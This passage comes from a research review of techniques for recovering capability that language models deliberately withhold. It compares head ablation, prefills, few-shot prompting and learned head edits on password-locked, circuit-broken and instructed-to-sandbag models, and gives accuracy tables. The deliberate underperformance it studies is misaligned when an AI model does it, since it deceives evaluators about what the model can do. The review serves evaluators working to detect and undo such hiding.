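The directions this method finds have a median absolute cosine of 0.05 with the password-built ones, about the same as the direction that recovered only 28%. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to whether both will work. The methods may have performed differently because a single gradient is accurate only for very small changes, whereas Tan and colleagues recalculate the model's response as the activations move. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and test questions also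 differed.

Calculating the Jacobian takes more computing than the ordinary runs a password-built graft needs, although the weights don't change.

A more serious limitation is that the method needs a short list of possible answers whose scores it can raise or lower. Tan and colleagues tested it only on four-choice questions and haven't shown how to set targets for programs or plans, which have no such list. Fine-tuning works with long answers and often needs only one worked example.

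### A prefilled answer in place of the password

A prefill often raises a locked model's accuracy, so Niyigaba and colleagues use runs with a prefill as a stand-in for unlocked runs, and ordinary runs without the password as the locked condition. They can build this contrast without the password, training or correct answers.

They use it to choose attention heads to switch off, so it replaces the password in a different kind of edit from a graft. For every pair of heads, they measure how closely the two heads' outputs vary together across questions. They find combinations of the two heads' outputs that correlate as strongly as possible, giving correlations ρ₁ to ρ_K, and combine these into one number:

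similarity = −½ Σᵣ ln(1 − ρᵣ²)

Strong correlations raise the similarity far more than moderate ones. Two heads with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 have a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.29 for two heads with correlations of 0.5 and 0.5.

The researchers link the most similar quarter of head pairs, and sort the heads into groups using the similarities from the honest condition. To get each head's share, they count its links to other heads in its group and divide by the number of other heads in the model. They then switch off the heads whose share drops most between the honest and sandbagging conditions, taking heads from each group in proportion to its size. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average share fell from 7.0% when the model was told to answer correctly to 5.9% when it was told to sandbag.

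This drop appeared in all four of the models they instructed to sandbag, with each of four ways of grouping the heads, and it was larger than the change from rewording the honest instruction. But they don't report the same measurement for password-locked models, where the contrast is between runs with and without a prefill. A prefill adds words just before the answer, so some of the change between those runs may come from the added words rather than the lock.

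The table shows their results on the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, as percent accuracy without the password. For the last row, the researchers started with the selected heads switched off and used correct demonstrations to learn a better edit to those heads.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
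| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Heads off | 57.6 | 51.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Heads off and prefill | 57.6 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Five-shot | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Heads off and five-shot | 58.4 | 52.7 | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned edit to the heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On three of the four models, switching off heads did almost exactly as well as the prefill used to find them, so an evaluator with one of those models could have used the prefill alone. As before, recovery can't be calculated from these accuracies.

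Combining the edit with prompting added only 0 to 1.35 percentage points. The scores are consistent with a test of 370 questions, so the largest gain was probably five questions. Niyigaba and colleagues correctly say that their method "improves or preserves" every prompting baseline, but gains this small could easily be chance.

One possible reason is that the password-locked models had little left to recover. Prefilling, five-shot prompting and switching off heads all reached 57% to 58% on the base model and 50% to 53% on the instruction-following one. Such different methods might give similar results because they all brought the model close to its unlocked accuracy. Testing the models with the password would settle this.

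The circuit-broken instruction-following model is the exception. The prefill did no better than guessing there, but switching off the heads found with it raised accuracy to 37%. Choosing the same number of heads by how much their activations changed gave only 4%, so the choice of heads mattered. A stand-in that barely unlocked the model could still be used to find useful heads, which is encouraging. But adding the prefill lowered accuracy to 26%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

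### Adding demonstrations

The learned edit is Niyigaba and colleagues' way of combining head selection with training on correct answers. If a head's output is z, they replace it with

gz + u(w·z)

where the number g and the vectors u and w are learned separately for each head. Both g and u start at zero, which makes the whole expression zero and so switches the head off. Training can then bring back part of the original output or change its direction. The model's own weights stay fixed.

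The learned edit beat both kinds of fine-tuning on three of the four locked models. On the fourth, the circuit-broken base model, full fine-tuning scored 58% and the learned edit 57%. But the demonstrations seem to have contributed almost nothing to the edit's success. Just switching off the selected heads scored five points higher than the learned edit on the password-locked base model and four points higher on the circuit-broken base model. On the other two models, learning added less than three points.

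The demonstrations helped much more when the models had only been told to sandbag. Switching the selected heads off gave MMLU accuracy of 53% in Mistral-24B and 65% in Qwen3-32B, while training them on the demonstrations gave 71% and 70%. The same training on randomly chosen heads gave only 55% and 50%, so the choice of heads mattered.

Combining the edit with prompting also worked better in those models. With five solved examples in the prompt, switching off the selected heads raised Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU accuracy from 20% to 47%, while switching off random heads raised it to only 25%. With a prefill, the gain was 17 points in GPT-OSS-20B but a quarter of a point in Qwen3-32B. For all these models, the researchers found the heads by comparing an honest instruction with a sandbagging one. An evaluator can make that comparison only when they control the instruction to sandbag, so these larger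 gains are weak evidence about a model whose trigger is unknown.

Another approach changes the weights slightly. Tan and colleagues report that Mack, Panickssery and Turner (2026) recovered locked capability with small adapters chosen by mathematically decomposing part of the model's computation.
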